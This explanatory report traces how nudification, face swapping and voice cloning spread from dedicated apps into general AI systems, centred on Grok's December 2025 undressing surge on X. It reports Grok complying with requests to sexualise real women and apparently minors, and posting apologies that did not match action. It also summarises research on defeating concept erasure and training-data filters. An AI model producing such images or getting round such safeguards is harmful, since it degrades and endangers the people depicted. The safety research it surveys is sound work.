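# How photo undressing, face swapping and voice cloning moved from niche apps into general AI platforms

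## What does it mean for a harmful capability to move into general platforms?

Nudification, face swapping and voice cloning use generative artificial intelligence (AI), software that makes new pictures, video or sound, to show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. At first, each required a special program and some technical skill. Ordinary chatbots, photo editors, speech services and social networks can now do the same things. Laws and company policies written for the special programs therefore have to cover products made mainly for other purposes.

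### The capabilities and their names

*Nudification* means using AI to turn a photo of a real, clothed person into a realistic nude or sexualised image. The underlying ability to repaint clothes in a photo also has lawful uses, such as letting a shopper upload a picture of herself to see how a coat would look, but abusers upload pictures of other people. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports that in 2023, girls in Brazil, Italy, South Korea and several other countries discovered that boys in their classes had turned their photos into nudes.

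Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's body. Some people use it to put a friend into a film scene or make a joke for a group chat, while others use it to put women into pornographic videos. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who found her own face in such videos, wrote that the goal is to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women". Voice cloning uses a recording to make a synthetic copy of a voice, which can be used to speak any text. It can help someone who is losing the power of speech to illness keep talking in a familiar voice, but a fraudster can also use it to phone a mother in her son's voice and ask for money.

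*Non-consensual intimate imagery* (NCII) means intimate images, real or AI-made, of an identifiable person who did not agree to anyone making or sharing them. *Child sexual abuse material* (CSAM) is sexual imagery of children, including imagery that AI has made or altered. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) map the technologies behind these images in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*. They note that campaigners reject the common phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" falsely implies consent. Sound can be intimate material too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added a ban on systems that produce such material to the European Union's AI Act, covers audio as well as pictures.

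Definitions differ on how much undressing counts. The EU ban on non-consensual material covers only intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover an edit that leaves a woman in an ordinary bikini. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study of the chatbot Grok on the social network X, counted swimwear and costume edits when they sexualised a real person. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, counted only sexually explicit material. The two studies' totals measure different things, so adding or ranking them would be a mistake.

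Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "Deepfakes" began posting videos that put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn performers. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of Reddit's deepfake forums had written FakeApp, an easy program for making more. Reddit banned the main forum that February, and many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes. On 23 June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which undressed women in photos and had a $50 paid version. VICE's *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman* exposed it, and the creator withdrew it on 27 June. By 2023 undressing had become a business: Lakatos (2023), in *A Revealing Picture*, counted 34 providers whose sites drew more than 24 million unique visitors that September. In December 2025 users of X began getting Grok to undress people in its public replies,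 at a peak of thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). The EU ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

### Two kinds of movement

A *dedicated tool*, such as DeepNude, is an app, site or bot built and sold for one harmful use. A *general system* is a chatbot, editor, speech service or platform that has many lawful uses but can also produce the harmful output. People who say nudification has "gone mainstream" may mean either of two developments, which call for different remedies.

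One is absorption, in which a general system gains the capability itself. This can happen without anyone setting out to build an undressing feature. A system that can replace a coat with a dress on request can also show the person wearing much less, unless something prevents it. Grok is the best-known case, but Ding and colleagues also cite WIRED's reporting that people used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis.

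The other is mainstream distribution, in which the dedicated tool stays the same but its sellers reach customers through ordinary adverts, search engines, app stores and social networks. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for undressing tools on Meta's platforms during 2025. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* traced a network of about 45,000 X accounts, very likely automated, that had been promoting a single undressing service since April 2025. App stores have also steered people to these tools. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) found that when testers typed "AI NS" into Apple's store, autocomplete suggested a longer search term, and the top ten results for that term included several undressing apps.

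On X, a general AI system has promoted dedicated undressing apps. Patane found users asking Grok which app had made a particular altered picture, or which was best at making such pictures, and Grok replying with the names of undressing services and links to them.

Whether a harmful capability is in a niche app or a general platform affects what a regulator or a company can do about it. Meta can delete an advert for an undressing site without taking anything from lawful customers, but a company that removes image editing from a chatbot also takes it from everyone who was using it to retouch holiday photos.

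Some products are hard to classify as either niche undressing apps or general tools. Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, lists 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photo or put her in minimal clothing. Many of these were general video generators or face-swapping apps. One, AI Dress Up, invites users to try outfits on pictures of themselves. When testers asked it for a nude torso, it blurred the result and warned that it had detected adult content, but then offered a "tap to view" button. Its Polish developer said that the app was never meant for undressing, and released a stricter version for Android within days. Together, the listed apps had 705 million downloads, but that figure includes people who only wanted to make a dancing avatar or a meme, so it is a poor measure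 of the volume of abuse.

### What changes when the tool is general

| | Dedicated tool | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Little or none | Most requests |
| Operator | Often anonymous, with spare web addresses | Usually a large, named company |
| Route to the user | Search result, advert, referral link or app listing | Already on the user's phone or in the feed |
| Output | Private until the user posts it somewhere | On a social network, public at once |

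The share of lawful requests is the hardest of these for anyone who wants to stop the abuse, because a filter on a general platform has to find a few bad requests among a great many harmless ones. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had made an image in some 51,000 of them, and the files were still available for 50,041. An AI model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked every flag, which left 1,526 cases in which a user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. That is about 3% of the image conversations and fewer than one in a thousand of all the conversations collected. X had restricted image editing in January, before the study period, so these figures can't be used as the rate for December.

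The wording of the requests makes it harder to tell harmful edits from harmless ones. Users rarely needed to ask for a nude. They asked Grok to open two shirt buttons, make a fabric transparent, or move a costume from one picture to another, and many of these edits would be unremarkable on the user's own photo. The text also doesn't show whether the person pictured consented. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, the user wrote as though they were that person, and the researchers had no way to check. On a site that sells undressing, the purpose of a request is already clear.

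But a large, identifiable operator is easier to regulate than an anonymous one. DeepNude's creator gave reporters only the name "Alberto". Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising one type of undressing site through ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, so blocking one would achieve little. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and runs on X, which Musk also owns. Within weeks of the first reports, the British media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general had opened investigations, and X had announced two rounds of restrictions. A company with user accounts can also see which accounts make the requests. In the Grok sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, which suggests that suspending a few accounts could have removed a good part of the problem.

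An identifiable company can still withhold data. X refused the researchers' request for official data access, and they gathered their sample through their own accounts. Restricting one route to a capability may also leave others open. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, but Ding and colleagues point out that free users could still reach the same model on Grok's website, in its mobile app and elsewhere on X.

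The third difference is that nobody has to look for the feature, which weakens the controls that outsiders have relied on. A dedicated service must be found and paid for, so outsiders have put pressure on the search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment companies it depends on. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to search companies and payment firms asking them to cut off undressing services. Such measures don't affect a feature inside an app that people already have. Apple did threaten to remove Grok from its store, as NBC News reported in April 2026, but that threat is difficult to carry out against a product with so many other uses, and both X and Grok were still in the Apple and Google stores in late January. Easier access probably also changes who commits the abuse. Someone who would never have paid $50 for DeepNude might type a short reply under a photo.

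Immediate publication applies to Grok on X far more than to a private chatbot. Fontana and colleagues describe the older process as four steps: get a tool, get a photo of the target, generate the image in private, and post it somewhere. On X, a user replies to a woman's own photo and Grok posts the result beneath it, so the image is made and distributed in one step, with no interval in which someone might reconsider. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main United States federal law on the subject, gives platforms 48 hours to act on a report, by which time people have already seen a public reply. On the other hand, the abuse is public, so researchers and regulators can count it. The company that makes the image also publishes it, so a single check before posting would stop both creation and distribution.

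Some general systems, called *open-weight models*, have no operator who can be pressed to prevent misuse. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and run or alter them outside the developer's control. Cui and colleagues traced the sexual images and videos on 4chan's request board to their likely source models. Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models with many lawful uses, accounted for more than two-fifths of the images, and Wan, an open video model, for about two-thirds of the videos. Models can also remain available elsewhere after a site bans them. Ding and colleagues report that after the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face.

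### Two ways of writing a ban

A law with a *purpose test* covers a tool only if it was designed, marketed or mainly used for the harm. Tennessee's 2025 law covers technology "designed for the purpose" of making the harmful material. The ban on nudification tools that British ministers tabled in February 2026, now part of the Crime and Policing Act, is similar. It applies where a reasonable person would consider a thing "made or supplied for use in generating" intimate images (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). The main advantage of a purpose test is that developers of ordinary software can see that it doesn't apply to them. The drawback is that it may not cover a general system, even one used to undress many people in images.

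A *safeguards test* covers any system that can cause the harm and lacks adequate protections. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make such material if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. The EU regulation combines the two approaches. A company breaks the ban if the harmful output is its system's intended purpose, or if that output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" protections. The second condition matters for AI Dress Up, whose developer could answer a purpose test by pointing to the outfits. A filter that detects nudity and then offers to display it would be very hard to defend as adequate. The weakness of the safeguards test is that somebody has to decide what is adequate for each system while methods of evasion keep changing.

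EU law also divides the duties between the *provider*, which puts an AI system on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority. Whether the ban applies to a provider depends on the system's purpose and protections. It applies to a deployer that used the system in order to make the prohibited material.

The move into general platforms raises three questions. The first is who is responsible when a user types the request and the same company's model generates the image and its platform publishes it. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly addressed technology companies, and two of those dealt with platforms that host images rather than the tools that make them. The second question is which safeguards work against users who ask for one small edit at a time, or who run a downloaded model with no company in between. The third is whether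 a ban on tools still works when the tool is also a photo editor.

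## How did general models come to do what dedicated tools did?

Developers trained DeepNude, the early face swappers and the first synthetic voices for one job each. The models that replaced them learned broad tasks, such as filling in the missing part of a picture, from huge collections of mostly ordinary material. Those broad skills made undressing, face swapping and voice cloning possible, which is also why developers have found these abilities hard to remove.

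### From one translation to any edit

DeepNude's creator told VICE that he had built it on pix2pix, an open-source program from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Pix2pix trains a network to turn one type of picture into another, such as a map into an aerial photo. A second network is trained to distinguish the results from real pictures, and the first is trained to produce results that the second classifies as real. Researchers call the pair a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The creator had seen a GAN turn daytime photos into night-time ones, and he realised that turning a clothed photo into a nude was the same kind of task. He trained his version on more than 10,000 nude photos of women.

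The app could do only that translation. When VICE's reporters gave it a photo of a man, it replaced his trousers with a vulva. It worked best on sharp, well-lit pictures of women in swimwear facing the camera, and it failed on some photos with odd angles, lighting or clothing. The creator hoped to add a male version, but that would have required collecting another set of pictures and training again.

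Diffusion models, the family to which Stable Diffusion belongs, learn a much wider task. In training, a program takes a captioned picture and mixes random noise into it:

x_t = α_t · x_0 + σ_t · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and α_t and σ_t set how much of each is present at step t. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption and must predict the noise. Once it can do this at every noise level, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it has a picture that fits the text. The training doesn't specify which objects matter, but to predict well across millions of pictures, the network must learn how cloth hangs and how a shoulder joins an arm.

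The same skill can repair or alter an existing photo. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the research behind Stable Diffusion, describes inpainting as filling masked regions of an image with new content, either to repair damage or to replace what is there. The visible part of the photo and the text together limit what can plausibly fill the gap. *GLIDE* (2021), from OpenAI, showed a model filling in part of a real photo from a written description.

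Users of these models still had to mark the region they wanted to change. Brooks, Holynski and Efros removed that step in *InstructPix2Pix* (2022). They used GPT-3, a language model, and Stable Diffusion to generate a large set of before-and-after pictures with matching instructions, then trained a new model on them. It edits a photo in seconds from one sentence, with no extra training for that photo. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey of the field, calls *InstructPix2Pix* the first study to learn editing from human instructions, such as "Remove the hat". Efros had also worked on the older pix2pix, which needed a new network for each kind of image translation.

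Suppose a user uploads a photo of a woman in a coat and asks for a summer dress instead. The model has to keep her face and the room unchanged. The photo doesn't show what is under the coat, so the model invents arms and shoulders that match her pose, her skin tone and the light. Removing her clothes takes the same abilities, though the request is worded differently and the model has to invent more skin. The model has no separate undressing function that a developer could delete. Evening dresses, gym kit and bikinis fall between the coat and nudity, and no step in the process marks where harmless edits end.

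Undressing edits can leave the rest of the photo almost untouched, which makes them hard to spot. Cui and colleagues ran sexual images from 4chan through a commercial AI-image detector. It tended to miss undressing edits because the face and background were authentic, so they trained their own detector, which found 2,363 more.

To draw a nude body, a model needs to have learned what one looks like, and it can learn this from general training data. Ding and colleagues cite research that found pornography, NCII or known CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION-400M and ImageNet, large image collections that developers and researchers have used for general purposes.

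### Faces

An undressing edit keeps the victim's own face, whereas a face swap has to copy a face into another picture. The face-swapping programs that spread from Reddit in late 2017 had to be trained separately for each pair of people. They used an encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, networks that rebuild a face from such a list. The user collected many pictures of two people, A and B, and trained the program with the same encoder for both but a separate decoder for each. Because the encoder had to work for both people, its numbers came to describe what the two sets of pictures had in common, such as expression, angle and lighting, while each decoder stored one person's features. To make the swap, the program sent a video frame of A through the encoder and then through B's decoder, which drew B's face with A's expression.

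Early face swappers such as DeepFaceLab used a shared encoder and decoders to swap faces. Ding and colleagues describe these programs as mainly GANs, but only some of them added an adversarial network, and they used it to sharpen the output.

Early face-swapping tools had to be trained again for each new pair of people. According to VICE, that took hundreds of images and days of processing in late 2017, but only a handful of images and a few hours by mid-2019. With diffusion models, according to Cui and colleagues, users came to train a small add-on for a general image model instead, using as few as 20 photographs of one person. The add-on holds only that person's likeness, because the general model can already draw people.

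Many current models need no training on the person. The user attaches a photo to the request, and the model works out the likeness afresh each time. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) calls this in-context identity and tests it on about 300 people. It uses a face-recognition network to score each output's cosine similarity to real photos of the person, where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 0.64 when it put someone in a new scene and 0.68 when it edited an existing photo. Over four successive edits, its score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53.

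Ren and colleagues work for Phota Labs, which sells a rival method that performed best in these tests, so they had a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of general models. The drift they measured is a nuisance for a photographer who wants an exact likeness, but it probably protects victims very little. A fake that circulates in a school with a girl's name attached can harm her even if the likeness is inexact.

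### Voices

For decades, companies made computer voices by recording an actor for many hours, cutting the recordings into fragments and joining them into new sentences. Neural networks made the joining unnecessary, but early ones still depended on an actor's recordings. Google's Tacotron 2, described in 2017, learned from 24.6 hours of speech by one professional speaker and could talk only in her voice.

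In 2018 another Google team used separate networks to represent a person's voice and to produce speech. The first trained on recordings of thousands of people until it could tell them apart, and in the process learned to summarise any voice as a list of numbers. The second learned to read text aloud in the voice that a list described. A few seconds of a stranger's speech were then enough to produce the list the second network needed.

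Microsoft's VALL-E, announced in January 2023, learned from about 60,000 hours of English speech by some 7,000 people. It was trained to predict the next piece of sound from a text and the preceding sound. Given a three-second recording and a new sentence, it speaks the sentence in the recorded voice, because the voice rarely changed partway through its training recordings. Researchers call such systems *zero-shot* because they can imitate a new speaker without any training on that speaker.

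### A general skill and one sample

Older face-swapping and voice-cloning systems computed an output y = f_A(x), where x is a video frame or a text and f_A is a network trained on many samples of person A. Newer ones compute y = f(x, a), where f is a network trained on a great many other people and a is one photo of A or a few seconds of A's speech. Training f is expensive, but a company does it only once, and f then works on anyone. Undressing tools changed somewhat differently. DeepNude already needed only one photo of its target, but it used a network built for that one task. A general model can now do the task from a one-sentence instruction.

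One result is that having few pictures online no longer protects anyone. A method that needs hundreds of images works mainly against famous people, which Cui and colleagues give as a reason why early abusers concentrated on celebrities. Another result is that developers now do the technical work. Users once had to gather pictures, own a powerful graphics card and tune the training, but now they only have to write a request.

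Lawful customers also pay for the general function f. Ren and colleagues list uses such as restoring blurred family photographs, putting the right faces into a wedding group, and making adverts with the same model in different settings. All of these need a system that can take an unfamiliar person from a photo and redraw them convincingly. A developer who wants to prevent abuse has to find a way to remove certain results while keeping that ability.

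### Filtering the training data

One approach is to remove the relevant pictures before training, which works in its broadest form. The GLIDE team tried to remove every picture that contained a person. According to *MagicBrush* (2023), the model then trained on 67 million pictures without people. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that the team couldn't get the model to produce an image of any person by prompting. But a general image service that can't draw people would have few customers.

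Narrower filters can fail because these models combine concepts they learned separately. A model that has seen astronauts and horses only in separate pictures can draw an astronaut on a horse. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, a toolkit for comparing ways of removing concepts, call retraining on curated data expensive and often ineffective for this reason. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out pictures that a classifier scored as highly sexual, but Creţu and colleagues cite later work that still got explicit images from the model. Even a perfect nudity filter would not prevent the bikini edits that people requested from Grok, because swimwear is common in holiday photos and shop catalogues.

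Models' ability to combine concepts matters most for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model that has learned about both children and adult sexual content may combine them to produce CSAM, even if it never trained on abuse images. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, therefore recommends removing depictions of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow its recommendations.

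Creţu and colleagues tested whether such a filter would work. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of the pictures with children, but it also flagged 35% of those without. In a collection of billions, it would miss millions of pictures of children.

They then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Since testing on real abuse material would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one. Their measure was the number of prompts that a user needs for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a single prompt succeeds with probability r, this is the smallest n for which

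1 − (1 − r)^n ≥ 0.95

For the filtered models, n was 12 prompts on one dataset and 9 on the other. Even at 12, more than a fifth of prompts succeeded. The filter did have some effect, since raters judged the children in these pictures to be about seven years older than those from the unfiltered models. But a short round of further training on ordinary pictures of children brought n back to the unfiltered level on one dataset and to within one prompt of it on the other.

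They also examined what a perfect filter would achieve, using Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt could make the model draw it. After further training on pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses, a combination the user had never supplied.

Glasses are a mild test because they appear on all sorts of people in training pictures, and a model may combine them with a child more easily than it would the material that the filter is meant to prevent. The prompt counts therefore don't carry over directly to that material. The test with the Pokémon character is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how good the filter is. Filtering also has drawbacks, since it removed more than a quarter of all the pictures and one of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds.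 Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Developers can also try to remove a concept after training, which researchers call *concept erasure*. One common method reverses the mechanism that makes a model follow its prompt. Normally the model predicts the noise twice, once with the text c and once with no text (∅), and exaggerates the difference so that the picture moves towards c. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, train the model towards the opposite target:

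ε* = ε(∅) − λ · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

The number λ sets the strength. After this training, a prompt that names the concept pushes the picture away from it.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, examine whether erasure removes a concept from a model or only makes the model avoid it. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. After erasure with one method, UCE, a classifier recognised the concept in 4% of images when the prompt named it, but in 71% after the researchers searched for an input that would bring it back. STEREO, a more thorough method, kept the figure to 6% under the same search. However, it did more damage to unrelated concepts, with a classifier accuracy of 53%, against 75% for UCE. *GRACE* (2026), which proposes another erasure method, also reports that stronger suppression disrupts neighbouring concepts and overall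 image quality.

In a test relevant to photo editing, Lu and colleagues had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 steps of generating a picture, then had the erased model finish it. The erased concept appeared in 62% of UCE's images and 21% of STEREO's. An editing model always starts from an existing picture, so a concept that does not appear when a prompt names it might still appear when the rest of the picture suggests it. Lu and colleagues did not test nudity, so it is unclear how far the result applies to undressing.

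Newer unlearning methods remove more of a model's ability to generate nudity than older ones, but not all of it. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) trained models on more varied examples of what to avoid and cut nudity detections by 44% and 52% compared with two older methods, on a benchmark of 4,703 images.

Further training can also undo erasure by accident. Li and colleagues took copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which various methods had erased nudity and trained them on four photos of a dog, as a hobbyist might to get pictures of a pet. With one of the strongest existing methods, the share of test prompts that produced nudity rose from 2% to 30%. Li and colleagues trace this to certain parts of the network that ordinary further training barely changes. When an erasure method stores its changes in those parts, later training tends to pull them back towards their original behaviour. Their own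 method leaves those parts alone, and the share rose only from 2% to 6%. With prompts optimised to defeat the erasure, it rose from 14% to 26%. Their detector also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies, so some of these images would not ordinarily be considered nude. They do not guarantee that their method withstands a user who deliberately trains the model on the erased concept, a limitation they say it shares with existing methods that change a model's parameters.

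Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. This type of erasure requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can't test it on the closed models behind the big chatbots, and there is little public evidence on how well it would work on them. A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls who can train it further, and it can add filters that check each request and each finished picture. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can remove the filters and retrain the model to restore whatever the developer erased.

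## How did undressing photos become a feature of general chatbots?

xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so the company can decide which requests the chatbot refuses. During 2025 xAI gave Grok an adult mode, and X made it easy to point the chatbot at other people's photos. By the last week of December, someone who came across a stranger's picture on X could ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear in public under her own post.

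### Spicy mode, public replies and the edit button

xAI built Grok into X in December 2024. In 2025, according to Digital Camera World, X began letting users tag the chatbot in a thread and get an answer there. People mostly used this to look things up and check claims, but they could also ask for a picture. In the policy brief *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, points out that these answers were public by default, whereas people who use a standalone chatbot choose whether to share what it makes.

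The first wave of undressing came in May 2025, when users replied to photos of women with "remove her clothes". Grok posted a version in lingerie or a bikini, or occasionally a link to a separate chat that contained one, but refused to show anyone fully nude. Gizmodo, crediting the news site 404 Media with the discovery, reported that the practice seemed to have caught on first in Kenya. After the coverage, Grok began answering such requests with "I can't help with that". The change suggests that xAI knew about the problem seven months before the winter surge and could make Grok refuse at least the most direct requests.

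In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which let paying users make pictures and videos from written descriptions and had a "spicy" setting for adult material. A reporter for The Verge got nude images of Taylor Swift from it without mentioning nudity, according to Hawkinson's *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds* (2025). In *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN quotes the same reporter, who wrote that rival video tools from Google and OpenAI had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity deepfakes.

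Spicy mode had some limits at first. Grok Imagine blocked a request for a pregnant Donald Trump, and users found nude videos slightly tricky to get, according to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). More importantly, the setting didn't work on uploaded photos of real people. Consumer groups acknowledged this in a letter that month calling for a federal investigation, which EPIC's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok's 'Spicy' mode* (2025) summarises. They objected that the mode would still make nude videos from pictures Grok had generated, which could look like specific people. Two state attorneys general have since alleged in lawsuits that xAI built the mode to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

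Users could edit real photos by tagging Grok in a reply. On 24 December Musk announced a second way to do this, an "edit image" option in the menu on any picture on X. Dupré notes in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (2026) that users could alter a picture without the permission or even the knowledge of the person who had posted it. X offered no effective way to opt out. A costume performer who goes by Mikomi posted a notice that she did not consent to Grok altering her photos and tried blocking the Grok account, but the edits continued.

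Musk had long promoted Grok as less restricted than its rivals. According to Indicator, CNN reported that the surge followed a meeting where he expressed frustration about the limits on Grok's image and video generation. Sexual material also helped Grok commercially. It made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic by June 2026, according to a report that Bell covered in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026). However, that figure dates from months after the surge and doesn't separate images of real people from images of invented ones.

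### From mid-December to 8 January

The trend began before the edit button existed. The Quint, an Indian news site, searched X for such requests and found that the first recent one to succeed came from an account in Canada on 17 December. The newsletter Garbage Day, which Dupré cites, found that between 20 and 22 December growing numbers of users asked first for a scantily clad picture and then for transparent clothes. According to Copyleaks' *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), some early requests came from adult performers who asked Grok to sexualise their own photos as advertising, and other users almost immediately made the same requests about women who had not agreed. Copyleaks sells software that detects AI-made images.

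The Quint saw requests rise on 27 December, when one user went from post to post asking Grok to show the women in them in less clothing. On 28 December the Grok account posted an apology for making a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Requests multiplied over the next few days, often in long threads in which each request was more explicit than the last. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the surge in use to 29 December.

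On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. In a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) date the surge in interest to these posts. Using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, they found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

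The edit button had been available for most of the first nine days, so it can't explain the jump by itself. Use was also climbing steeply before Musk's posts showed the feature to a far larger audience. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) gives a total of 4.6 million images for a period that began two days earlier, on 29 December. If the two totals are comparable, Grok posted roughly 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which is most of the 311,762 images it posted in the first nine days.

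On New Year's Day, a 23-year-old student called Maddie found that two strangers had used Grok to alter a photo of her and her boyfriend in a bar. One had asked it to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other to replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing. When she reported another post by one of the two users, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules. The images were still up when Bloomberg published her story, which The Star republished as *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

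Musk reacted to the complaints on 2 January with a laughing emoji. That day the Grok account posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". News outlets quoted the post, as did Fatimah (2026) in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. But a chatbot generates such posts in answer to users, so they are poor evidence of what the company is doing. Victims who argued with Grok under the altered pictures often got an apology and a promise to remove them, but many of the pictures stayed up.

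On 3 January, when the French and Indian authorities were already pressing X, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The same day, one user made about 50 sexualised images of women at work from webinar screenshots and office photos, and tagged one of the women in the results. She has since deleted her account, according to Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* (2026).

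By 6 January X had started to block some phrases, but Copyleaks found users getting similar results with indirect wording. Fortune (2026) reported that day that some direct wording still worked too, such as "put her in a transparent bikini". *'Abusive' AI undressing trend is taking over X* (The Independent, 2026) reports that when the British regulator Ofcom posted a statement of concern, Grok replied with Ofcom's logo in a bikini. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced on 6 January that engagement over the previous few days had been the highest in the company's history, but did not mention the images.

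On 7 January users were using Grok to put women in swastika bikinis, and one of their targets was a Holocaust survivor. For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, collected abusive requests from one hour of that day. It found that requests about men were less often sexual than those about women and more often meant to ridicule, for example by making the man fat or dressing him as a terrorist. X then limited image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, on 8 January according to the Times and 9 January according to most other accounts.

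### How many images?

Several groups measured the surge while it was happening or soon afterwards. Each counted something different.

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks | Part of 31 December | Sexualised edits of seemingly real women, with no clear sign of consent | About 1 a minute |
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 Grok images | 53% of images |
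| Reuters, in Fatimah | 10 minutes on 2 January | Requests to put people in bikinis | 102 |
| Genevieve Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| CIR | 1 hour on 7 January | Requests for abusive edits | 1,625 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone | 65% of 4.6 million |

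Copyleaks' figure of one image a minute, or about 1,440 a day, is the lowest because its method was the simplest and its criteria were among the strictest. Its staff briefly browsed the Grok account's public photo tab and counted an image only if it seemed to show a real woman, the user had asked for a sexual change, and nothing suggested that she had agreed. The figure covers only the images they happened to see while scrolling.

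Reuters and CIR counted requests, which may or may not have produced an image. CIR found its requests by searching for keywords, so its finding that 98% of the requests about women were sexualised applies to the requests that matched its search and is weak evidence about Grok requests in general.

Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, compared Grok with the dedicated tools. Over the same 24 hours, the five leading undressing websites averaged 79 new images an hour per site, or about 395 combined. Grok's 6,700 an hour was about 17 times that. (Indicator mistakenly gave 6,700 as the total for the whole day.) The comparison is biased in both directions. Oh counted suggestive pictures from Grok as well as undressing, which inflates Grok's figure, but the websites' totals presumably leave out images that customers made but never published.

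Oh's hourly figure may still be too low. Oh estimated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that held for those 24 hours, the account was posting a total of about 7,900 images an hour. The Times' total of 4.4 million over nine days averages about 20,000 an hour. Either Oh's collection missed many of the posts or the account posted much less on 5 January than was typical that week.

For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users, without filtering by subject, and had Google's Gemini model describe each one. People appeared in 94% of the images, and 53% of all the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. Of those people, 81% were women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. Multiplying 53% by 81% suggests that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing.

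Conger and colleagues found nearly the same share by a different method. They ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through one AI model that picked out women and another that judged whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They describe the resulting 41%, or about 1.8 million images, as a conservative minimum. Two teams using different models on samples from adjoining weeks therefore found that at least two in five of Grok's images showed women in sexualised or very revealing form, which is better evidence than either figure alone.

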